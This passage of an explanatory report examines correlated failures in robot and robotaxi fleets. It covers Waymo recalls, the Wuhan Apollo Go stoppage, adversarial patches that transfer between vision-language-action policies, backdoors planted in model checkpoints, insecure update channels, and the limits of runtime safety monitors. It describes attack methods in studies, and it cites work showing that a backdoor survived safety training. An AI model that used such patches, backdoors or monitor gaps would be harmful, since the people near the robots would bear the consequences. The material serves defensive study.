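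On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes differently, by driving between the cones that separated them from open lanes. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. These 13 entries are a minimum because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also mentions "other events" without listing them.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated in its filing that all of them had the defect. It wrote that the vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026), the company attributed the incidents to a software issue. Its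 cars kept operating on ordinary streets.

In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements without giving details. According to an amended version from 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one.

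Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. It finished 79 days after the first listed entry and 42 days after the seven entries in the Bay Area, though it had noticed the problem within nine days of the first entry. In the k + NeL model, the six entries before Waymo recognized the problem correspond to k, and the seven during the delay correspond to NeL.

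Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. The filing does not give exact locations, but most likely several cars reached the same closure. A construction zone stays in place for hours, and each car that reaches it encounters nearly the same arrangement of signs and cones. The case falls between repeated and simultaneous failure. A cloud outage can stop cars all over a city at once, but a misread work zone affects only the cars that drive up to it, and an operator that learns of the first entry quickly enough can divert the rest.

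The June remedy did not end the problem. Waymo listed eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company blamed "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It is still unclear whether the June software missed part of the old flaw or the cars had a second one.

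### The recalls side by side

The table compares the construction-zone recall with five others. Figures for the first four recalls come from the filings, including NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Figures for the two November recalls come from Carscoops and Claims Journal.

| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents listed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Software, November–December 2024 |
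| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 | Software and operational changes, June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving; permanent remedy pending |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

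In each of the four filings, Waymo estimates that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. It identified the affected vehicles by their software and driverless capabilities, so it could treat the defect as present in every one without testing them individually. Yet the listed incidents involve at most 1.3% of the vehicles in the gates recall and less than 0.4% in each of the others. The rest presumably never encountered the trigger or encountered it without a recorded incident.

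The incident counts do not reliably measure how dangerous each defect was. Waymo acted on the flooded-road defect after one event, while the 16 collisions with gates and chains, none of which injured anyone, occurred between December 2022 and December 2024. Recalls also cover only flaws that somebody found and judged serious enough to report. Waymo filed the gates recall more than four months after every car had the new software, and wrote that it did so to meet its reporting obligations.

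### Did the weights cause the failures?

None of these recalls establishes that a neural network's weights were at fault. Waymo gave no cause in the designated field of any of the four filings, and its descriptions of the defects fit several explanations. For example, a car might fail to recognise a construction zone because a network misread the cones, because the map was out of date, or because hand-written code discarded a correct detection. In the gates filing, Waymo attributes the defect to either how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them.

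The school-bus case comes closest, because neural networks usually make the predictions. But "changes to the method" of prediction could mean new weights, a new network or new code around the existing network. The mistake also depended on the features for yielding to priority vehicles, which engineers may have written by hand.

Waymo could settle the question by replaying the sensor recordings from an incident through the full driving system, changing only the weights of one network. If the simulated car then stopped for the bus, the original weights would be at least part of the explanation.

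Whether the flaw is in a line of code or in a network's weights affects how a maker should repair it. An engineer who finds a wrong number in code can often change it without affecting anything else, whereas retraining a network to fix one situation may alter its behaviour in others. The distinction matters less for the number of vehicles affected, because copying reproduces a bad line of code as faithfully as bad weights.

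### One repair for every vehicle

Copying one policy to every robot also spreads repairs. Waymo took 14 days to install the new construction-zone software on every recalled vehicle, and its limits on flooded roads took effect even faster. A human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Waymo can reach its whole fleet because it owns the cars. The maker of a household robot would have a harder time because some owners will postpone the update or leave their robots switched off for months.

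A repair that doesn't work is just as widespread as the flaw it was meant to fix. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA has identified happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem.

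NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its recalls might suggest. In its own comparisons with human drivers, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops) and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). On 23 January 2026, however, one of its cars struck and injured a child near an elementary school, which NHTSA is investigating.

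A fleet can have both a good crash record and a string of recalls, because a crash rate is an average over every mile and most miles are uneventful. Driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate, and a serious flaw in an uncommon situation may not raise it much either. If a new flaw doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, the company could still report 90% fewer than human drivers.

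## Why one attack can work on every copy

The flaws in Waymo's cars surfaced by accident, but an attacker can search for an input that makes robots fail. If the robots share weights, the attacker needs to find it only once.

### Inputs made to mislead a network

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a neural network respond wrongly. It need not look suspicious. A sticker that looks like meaningless coloured blotches to a household robot's owner may make the robot reach a hand's width to the left of every glass.

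Such stickers can work because they are missing from the recordings, like the sunlit shelf. Most odd pictures do little harm, though, because each blotch in a random pattern changes the numbers inside the network slightly, and these changes largely cancel out. The attacker uses a computer to search for a rare pattern whose effects add up.

The attack input can also be a sentence. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes rewording requests to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things they had refused to do when asked directly.

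Most of the robot experiments use a patch, which is a small square pattern in the camera's view. Researchers call a patch universal if it works across many pictures and tasks. They say it transfers if it also works on a policy other than the one they built it on.

### When the weights are identical

Because the robots have identical weights, a patch that misleads one will mislead any other that sees the same image. Their images differ in angle and light, but a universal patch works across many angles and lighting conditions. An attacker can therefore buy one robot, test a patch on it in private, and expect the patch to work on the rest of the fleet. A burglar who learns how to distract one security guard can be much less sure that the same trick will work on another.

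In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how strong such a patch can be. They built theirs on OpenVLA-7B, a freely available VLA, and made it cover about 5% of the picture. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten household-style tasks, the patch cut the same model's success rate from 76.5% to 0.5%. A patch of random noise lowered it only to 71.7%, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern and not from hiding part of the scene.

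### When the policies differ

Lu and colleagues then tried the patch on policies with different weights. OpenVLA-OFT has the same backbone as OpenVLA-7B but a different fine-tuning recipe. The patch cut the success rate of a version trained on all four groups of tasks from 98% to 6%. Four other versions, each trained on one group, fell from 97% to 44% on average. The version for long tasks dropped to 3%, and the one for spatial tasks to 66%. π0, a VLA with a different backbone and different training data, fell only from 92% to 86%.

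To explain why a patch transfers at all, Lu and colleagues compared the numbers that two policies compute internally from the same pictures. Weighted sums of one policy's numbers accounted for about 65% of the variation in the other's. If the match were close enough, a patch that shifts the first policy's numbers by a distance d would have to shift the second's by at least

σd − ε

σ is the smallest factor by which the weighted sums can multiply a distance, and ε is the most that the unexplained part can subtract from the resulting shift. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1, a shift of 10 in one policy guarantees a shift of at least 4 in the other. The guarantee disappears if σ is close to zero, which is quite possible here because the two sets of numbers matched closely only in some directions. Also, a shift in the internal numbers doesn't always ruin the robot's movement.

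Two studies from November 2026 show that π0 is less resistant than it first looked. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a patch using FastWAM, a newer type of policy that uses predictions of how the scene will change. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tablecloth pattern using OpenVLA-OFT, then tried it on π0 and its successor π0.5. The table gives average success rates in LIBERO. The rows for OpenVLA-7B come from Lu and colleagues.

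| Pattern built on | Policy tested | No pattern | Random pattern | Attack pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | OpenVLA-7B | 77% | 72% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-7B | OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | 98% | – | 6% |
| OpenVLA-7B | OpenVLA-OFT, four separate versions | 97% | – | 44% |
| OpenVLA-7B | π0 | 92% | – | 86% |
| FastWAM | FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 35% |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% |
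| FastWAM | π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | 90% | 56% | 13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | 94% | 86% | 49% |

π0 lost 17 percentage points to a random patch in one study and 34 to a random tablecloth in the other, so part of its collapse is due to sensitivity to clutter. The six points it lost in the 2025 study are fewer than it lost to either random pattern, so they are hardly evidence of transfer. The position of the patch also made a large difference. With the FastWAM patch at three places on the table chosen without regard to the objects, π0 still succeeded in 50% to 77% of runs.

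When *One Patch, Many Policies* rebuilt the 2025 attack on FastWAM and used the new study's placement, π0 fell to 49%. The weak transfer in 2025 therefore came from one combination of patch, source policy and placement, not from a fixed property of π0.

Some policies resisted a patch built on a different policy. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch built on one version of OpenVLA, and the other three versions failed almost every task. Success on UniVLA, which represents actions differently, fell from above 90% to below 20% in three of four versions, but only to 75% in the fourth. CronusVLA, which uses several camera frames instead of one, succeeded 86–96% of the time without the patch and 72–88% with it. It is unclear why CronusVLA held up. Architecture alone doesn't explain resistance, because the fourth UniVLA version has the same architecture as the three that fell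 below 20%.

Fu and colleagues think patches transfer because every such policy must find its own arm in the picture before planning a movement. Their patches came to resemble parts of robot arms, and an ordinary picture of an arm raised one OpenVLA version's failure rate from 16% to 66%. But the same picture barely affected most versions of UniVLA and CronusVLA, so their explanation is at best partial.

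Policies that look unrelated may also share a component. *TAPDreamer* (2026) describes a patch that worked on several architectures. It was built using only a public visual encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, without access to the policies' actions or predictions. So a company that keeps its weights secret may still be exposed through a component that anyone can download.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar point about the AI models that write and check software. It lists adversarial inputs that transfer between models as a consequence of the models' shared ancestry.

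### Tests on real robots

Nearly all these figures come from simulation. For the results that Lu and colleagues label "physical", they built the patch from recordings of real robots but still tested it in simulation. This patch was weaker, leaving the two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT with success rates of 40% and 62% instead of 6% and 44%.

Lu and colleagues ran only one trial on a real robot, with three tasks and three runs of each, and the robot failed all nine runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 70%, and they call the trial qualitative.

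They give two reasons why physical attacks are harder. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion. Real robots also smooth their movements and have some mechanical slack, which can partly make up for a wrong decision. Only the first reason could explain the weaker results in their tables, because those tests involved no real robot. The second may well matter in a kitchen.

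*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, reports a larger physical trial. π0 policies controlled a tabletop arm for 100 runs of each of four tasks in each condition. Printed patches cut average success from 68% to 20%. This is good evidence that a patch can work outside a simulator, but not that it transfers between unrelated policies, since the attack generally targeted the policy under test.

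All these studies count a task as failed whatever the arm does instead, although stopping short of a cup is much less serious than knocking it over. Some failures were specific, however. In one run with the tablecloth, the robot put milk in the basket instead of ketchup. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, when the patch was beneath the second of two objects, the robot had handled the first correctly in about nine out of ten failed runs. An attacker might therefore be able to choose which object a robot mishandles.

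### What defences have achieved

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds misleading pictures, paired with the correct responses, to the training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a maker has to repeat this training for every policy. They trained two policies to resist a patch, recorded how the weights of each visual encoder changed, and added a combination of those changes to a third policy that had learned different tasks. In simulation, on tasks defined by a goal, the third policy's success rate under attack rose from 22% to 95%, and its performance without an attack did not fall.

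The protection was narrower than that figure suggests. When the researchers rebuilt the patch to target the repaired policy, the policy's success rate fell to 81%, and it was 47% on long tasks. On the older OpenVLA, the repair raised the success rate on goal tasks from zero to 59% against the original type of attack, but to only 2% against a second type. A different training method gave 72% against the second type, so the protection depends heavily on which attacks the training included. On the real arm, the repair raised the success rate from 20% to 46%, recovering about half of the loss caused by the printed patches.

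The repair method works only between policies whose visual encoders started from the same weights, so a shared backbone helps the repair transfer as well as the attack. But once every robot has the same repaired checkpoint, an attacker has to rebuild the adversarial patch only once to target the whole fleet again.

Barez argues for protection that does not depend on the AI model being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. A patch that fools the policy has no effect on the brake, but it could still defeat a protected zone if it also misleads a neural network the robot uses to find people.

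### Attacks that reach the whole fleet at once

A patch affects only the robots whose cameras see it. The attacker would have to place it in each kitchen or persuade households to do so, perhaps by selling a popular tablecloth with the patch printed on it. The fraction s of the fleet that sees the patch will usually be small, and the robot maker may notice the early failures before many more robots are exposed.

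The maker's own server would deliver a compromised update to the fleet. An attacker who alters a checkpoint before the maker approves it could give every robot a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. The attacker could then broadcast the trigger and make all the robots fail together. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model and could activate it with a secret code word.

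Ordinary testing may not reveal a backdoor, since the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. Further training may not remove it either. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training did not remove a language model's planted behaviour of inserting exploitable bugs into code.

An attacker can also try to replace the file on its way to the robot. Robots should prevent this by checking that an update came from the maker, but some haven't. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes robot vacuums that downloaded code without verifying it, which could let an attacker send them malicious updates.

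Other attacks go through the network and don't touch the weights. Each Shark robot vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the maker's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the service did not restrict each certificate to its own vacuum, so anyone who extracted one could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. A security researcher known as tokay0 found the flaw and demonstrated it on two vacuums he had bought.

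*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that in 24 hours of watching one region, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers and got responses from about 674,000 devices. That is well over a hundred times the size of Waymo's fleet. The figure counts vacuums that may have been within reach, whether or not anyone attacked them. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics, 2026) notes that there is no public evidence of criminal use.

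The researcher reported the flaw to the maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026, and the company fixed it 141 days later, on 20 July. SharkNinja made the repair in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. Giving the vacuums different policies would not have helped, because the flaw lay in what the cloud service allowed.

Some attacks may need no central server. Modern Robotics reports that a researcher took control of Unitree's G1 humanoid over Bluetooth, and that he says one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next one in range. He tested this on two robots in one room. Unitree has since released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack.

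### The 2003 argument about software monoculture

The security case against uniform software is older than VLAs. As Ghanem notes, Geer and colleagues made it for operating systems in 2003. Most personal computers then ran Microsoft Windows, so they shared its flaws. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could use one flaw to infect nearly all of them, and each infected computer would attack others. Geer and colleagues wanted users and governments to rely on a wider mix of systems.

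Their argument involves both a shared flaw and a way for the attack to spread. A patch on a table exploits the shared flaw but doesn't spread, because a robot misled by it doesn't put patches in other people's kitchens. The Unitree attack exploits a shared flaw and also spreads, so it more closely resembles a pathogen that has adapted to a common host.

One objection to Geer and colleagues is that variety creates more code to defend. An operator with four policies has to do more training and testing and protect four sets of files from tampering. The repair that Zhang and colleagues transferred between policies would not work on an incompatible backbone, so four unrelated policies might need four separate repairs.

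Using several policies also gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one, just as it makes an accidental flaw somewhere in the fleet more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20% chance of breaking each policy. If a hospital uses four policies instead of one, the chance of getting into at least one robot, which is all a spy needs, rises from 20% to 59%. The chance of getting into all of them, which a saboteur would need to stop every robot in the building, falls from 20% to 0.16%.

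Using different policies may not protect a fleet if attacks transfer between them, and the patch experiments give some idea of how much this matters. If a fleet were split equally between the all-task version of OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and every robot met the 2025 patch, average success would fall to 46%, compared with 6% if every robot ran OpenVLA-OFT. If a fleet were split equally among the five policies in *One Patch, Many Policies*, and every robot met that paper's patch, average success would be 38%, compared with 35% if every robot ran FastWAM, the policy used to build the patch.

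That comparison may be too pessimistic. All five policies could perform the same simulated tasks, so they had probably learned from many of the same examples. Policies that different companies trained on separate recordings might have less in common. Nobody appears to have tested one patch on a mixed fleet of real robots.

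## Shared cloud services, fallback rules and safety monitors

Robots can also fail together when nothing is wrong with any policy. Many robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In each city, the cars depended on the same remote services and followed the same rules for when those services didn't respond. The policy's weights probably had little to do with either stoppage.

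### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped in traffic and could not move. Early the next morning, police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries.

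In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. A later Chinese account, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so probably between a tenth and a half of them stopped. The earlier worked example of a simultaneous failure assumed a share of only one in a hundred.

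One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of ring road when the car stopped. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The app still showed the trip as under way, and nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recording that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

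Other passengers had mixed success getting help. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one waited ten minutes for staff who were due in five according to the car's screen, then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another pressed the button repeatedly but was cut off each time, and had to call the hotline more than 20 times to get through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A customer service agent told City News Service that staff needed a vehicle number to look into a problem, and claimed to know nothing of a wider malfunction (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

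Reports conflict on whether there were collisions. Reuters and AP mention none. Wang describes online videos of other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, and 凤凰网's July account refers to several such crashes without giving a source. Police reported no injuries, which would be consistent with minor collisions.

The cause is also unconfirmed. 凤凰网 states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either was possible.

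Passengers' experiences fit a communication breakdown better than a flaw in how a neural network reads camera images. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so it could probably still drive. An image-reading flaw would also be unlikely to stop a hundred cars on different roads in one evening. But something else, such as a faulty update, could have caused the loss of contact, and outsiders can't check this without Baidu's logs.

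Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. FintecDaily reports that, by 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), 虎嗅网's 27 November analysis of the Wuhan service, gives no cause either.

Apollo Go confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended service throughout Wuhan. At the beginning of August, some residents could call a car again in three outer districts, although users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. It's unclear whether normal service had resumed. In November, local officials said the cars were doing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial operation, according to 虎嗅网.

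The stoppage also affected companies that shared no software with Baidu, because the regulatory response applied to them too. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Robotaxi companies could not add cars, start new pilot projects or enter more cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). The authorities started granting permission again in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

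### The San Francisco power cut

In the San Francisco power cut described earlier, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights faster than remote staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment and was still using them with a much larger fleet.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company eventually suspended service, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to depots in waves.

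A more capable policy might have asked for confirmation less often, so the weights were relevant. But the 20 December power cut differed from smaller ones in how many cars needed help at the same time.

Waymo told California's utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA lists at least three cars that did so, and two fires that firefighters had trouble reaching, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

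*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet involved at 800 to 1,000 cars. This supports the suspicion that the figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts some cars more than once.

### A fallback that works for one car

Stopping in place is a reasonable fallback for a single robotaxi that loses its connection, because other drivers can go around it and a crew soon arrives. But if a hundred cars stop at once, the next lane may be blocked too, and the crew may be busy elsewhere or stuck in the jam.

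A minimal risk condition is the state an automated vehicle puts itself into when it cannot finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard for that state. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be called level 4, the industry's label for cars that don't need a human to take over.

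A better fallback would let the car use whatever still works. When a car loses its connection, its sensors and steering usually still work, so it could drive slowly to the next exit or pull over, as Zhu recommends and as China's draft safety standard for automated driving would in effect require. But no one could help if a second problem occurred while it was driving. A stretch of ring road may also have too little shoulder space for every car that needs to stop, so some cars would need another fallback.

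Staggering the robots' responses can help when the problem isn't urgent. Waymo's cars returned to the depots in waves, which kept them from adding to the congestion all at once. Network engineers similarly make each device wait a random time before reconnecting after an outage, so that the devices don't overwhelm the server together.

The better rule for a household robot holding a pan of hot oil is to put the pan down on the nearest clear surface and then stop. If every robot in the district does this in the same minute, it causes little further harm because the robots are in separate kitchens. But twenty delivery robots that stop in a hospital's corridors could block beds and each other.

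To find this problem, the operator has to cut the connection to many robots at once, at least in simulation, and observe the effect on surrounding traffic. Testing one robot at a time will not reveal it, since each robot behaves as intended. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads, and for local officials to help write them.

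### Remote staff as a shared resource

A remote assistance centre can seem well staffed for years and still fail when the whole fleet asks for help at once. Suppose each robotaxi normally asks for help at random, once every five hours on average, and each request takes about a minute to handle. A fleet of 1,000 cars then keeps just over three people busy on average. With eight people on duty, at least 95% of requests get an immediate answer.

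When the power fails, each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. Eight people can release eight cars a minute, so after an hour or so only about 8 × 15 = 120 cars are driving. Another eight are being helped and 872 are waiting in the road. If the outage continues, the average wait approaches 872/8 = 109 minutes.

The table repeats the calculation for other fleet sizes, each with just enough staff to answer 95% of requests immediately on an ordinary day. The staff numbers come from a standard formula for call centres.

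| Cars in fleet | Staff on duty | Cars per staff member | Cars still driving in the power cut | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 30% | 34 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 | 125 | 12% | 109 minutes |
| 10,000 | 45 | 222 | 7% | 206 minutes |

All three fleets give good service on an ordinary day, but the largest has the fewest spare staff per car in an emergency. Random peaks in demand average out in a large fleet, so the operator can save money by having fewer staff per car. When demand rises for every car at once, it doesn't average out, and there are too few staff. The inputs are invented, but the effect may help explain why a procedure that suited Waymo's early fleet failed later.

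To keep up during the power cut, the operator of the 1,000 cars would need at least 63 people, or it could keep its eight staff and have each car send a request only about once every two hours of driving. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This saves staff time, but it also removes from every car a human check that might have caught a mistake.

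Smith also suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the shortage alone would. If one robotaxi is blocking five others, helping it first frees all six. A system that treats each car as a separate case, as when the customer service agent in Wuhan needed a vehicle number, would not give the blocking car priority.

### A separate safety layer in each robot

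Since remote help can fail for every robot at once, many engineers want each robot to have its own onboard safeguards. One is a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the policy's commands while the robot is working and can override them. It doesn't need a network connection, and it can be simple enough for people to check completely.

The best-known arrangement is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine without damaging it. A complex controller, in this case the learned policy, normally controls the robot. A simple controller can only do something basic, such as brake. Before each command reaches the motors, the monitor calculates where the command would take the robot. If the simple controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the simple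 controller takes over.

In mathematical terms, let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. If the robot is in state x and the policy proposes command u, let f(x, u) be the state it would reach one step later. The monitor allows u only if

f(x, u) is in R

A robot that starts in R will then stay there, because it either carries out a command that keeps it in R or hands control to a controller that can. This guarantee holds for any output of the policy, including one caused by a patch or a backdoor, provided that R and f are correct.

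A speed limit for the household robot's arm shows how this works. The arm must not be moving when it touches a person. It takes t = 0.1 seconds to react and then slows down at a = 2 metres per second squared, so from speed v it needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. If the nearest person is d metres away and the designers want 0.1 metres to spare, the monitor allows a speed only if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d − 0.1

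The arm's speed limit is about 1.1 metres per second when a person is half a metre away, and about 0.5 metres per second at 20 centimetres. If a misleading sticker causes the policy to command 1.5 metres per second towards someone half a metre away, the arm would need 0.71 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes.

The calculation assumes the person stands still. If a child one metre away is running towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the safe speed drops from about 1.7 to 0.95 metres per second. The calculation also assumes the brakes always work equally well, although an arm holding a full pan may slow down less quickly than an empty arm. The designers have to choose values that cover the worst case they expect, which makes the robot slower.

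### What a monitor misses

The speed limit would not prevent the failure at the sunlit shelf. The arm moves at a permitted speed with nobody near it, then opens the gripper over empty space, and no rule covers when it may release a glass.

An engineer could add a monitor that measures the force on the robot's wrist. A 300-gram glass pulls on the wrist with a force of about 3 newtons, and most of that pull disappears when the glass rests on a shelf. The monitor could keep the gripper shut until the reading has fallen by half. This would stop the robot from releasing the glass too early, whether the mistake came from sunlight, a bad update or a patch, since none of these changes the glass's weight.

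But the same rule would stop the robot from dropping laundry into a basket, so the rule needs an exception for laundry. The robot must then know whether it is holding a towel or a glass, and it probably gets this information from the policy or another neural network. Each such exception makes the simple layer slightly more complex and less separate from the learned parts of the system.

Some harmful acts don't exceed any physical limit. For example, a robot can put drain cleaner on the children's shelf slowly and gently. Even a correct detection doesn't help without a suitable response, as in the Waymo defect where a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

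A monitor can also fail because it relies on the same sensors as the policy. If low sun hides a person's hand from the shared camera, the network that estimates d may output two metres when the true distance is 20 centimetres. The formula is still correct, but with the wrong distance it permits a dangerous speed. A pressure-sensitive covering on the arm would be more independent, though it detects a person only on contact.

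The beta-factor reasoning used earlier for two pumps also gives an estimate of this overlap's effect. Say one in 10,000 of the policy's movements is dangerous, and the monitor misses one dangerous movement in 100. If these failures are independent, one movement in a million is dangerous and gets past the monitor. If a tenth of the dangerous movements come from conditions that also make the monitor miss them, about 11 in a million get through. The monitor is still worth having because it stops nearly nine out of ten dangerous movements, but a maker that advertised a rate of one in a million would be understating it by a factor of about eleven.

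Finally, the simple controller needs a safe action to take. An arm on a fixed base can brake. A humanoid that freezes in the middle of a step falls over, perhaps onto a nearby person, so its simple controller must at least be able to balance. Stopping can also be dangerous for a car in the middle lane of a ring road.

### When every robot has the same monitor

The maker normally copies the monitor to every robot along with the policy, so any gap in the monitor is fleet-wide too. The monitor can also cause a new kind of fleet-wide failure by stopping robots that were working properly.

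A monitor might stop the arm whenever the latest camera picture is more than a tenth of a second old, because a robot shouldn't move on stale information. On an ordinary day, a loose cable or a busy processor might trigger it on one robot in 10,000, or 100 robots in a fleet of a million. But if a fault in the maker's time server sets the robots' clocks half a second ahead while the cameras keep the old time, every picture looks stale and every robot stops. Records from ordinary days wouldn't reveal this risk.

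If the reported cause is right, something similar happened in Wuhan. The rule to stop after losing contact was a safety measure, and it appears to have worked as designed in each car. The designers could have avoided this failure by making the cars less dependent on the cloud, but any condition that a monitor checks can in principle go wrong for the whole fleet if all the robots get it from one source.

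Makers can reduce the risk by having the monitor use only the robot's own measurements, such as the time between pictures on its own clock. They can also fit two different monitors, but must then decide what happens if the monitors disagree. Suppose each misses 1% of dangerous movements and falsely stops one robot in 1,000 on a given day, and they fail independently. If either monitor can stop the robot, the pair misses only 0.01% of dangerous movements but falsely stops about two robots in 1,000 that day. If both must agree before the robot stops, the pair misses about 2% of dangerous movements but falsely stops at most about one robot in a million.

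| Rule for stopping | Dangerous movements missed | Robots falsely stopped per day, in a fleet of a million |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1,000 |
| Either of two monitors can stop the robot | 0.01% | about 2,000 |
| Both must agree to stop the robot | about 2% | 1 |

For a kitchen arm, the rule in the middle row is the natural choice because an unnecessary stop usually only wastes some time. However, under this rule a fault shared by all copies of either monitor can stop the whole fleet. Requiring both monitors to agree before stopping the robot protects against that, but misses twice as many dangerous movements as one monitor would. For a robotaxi on a ring road, a false stop can itself be dangerous, so neither rule is clearly better until the car has somewhere safer to stop than its lane.

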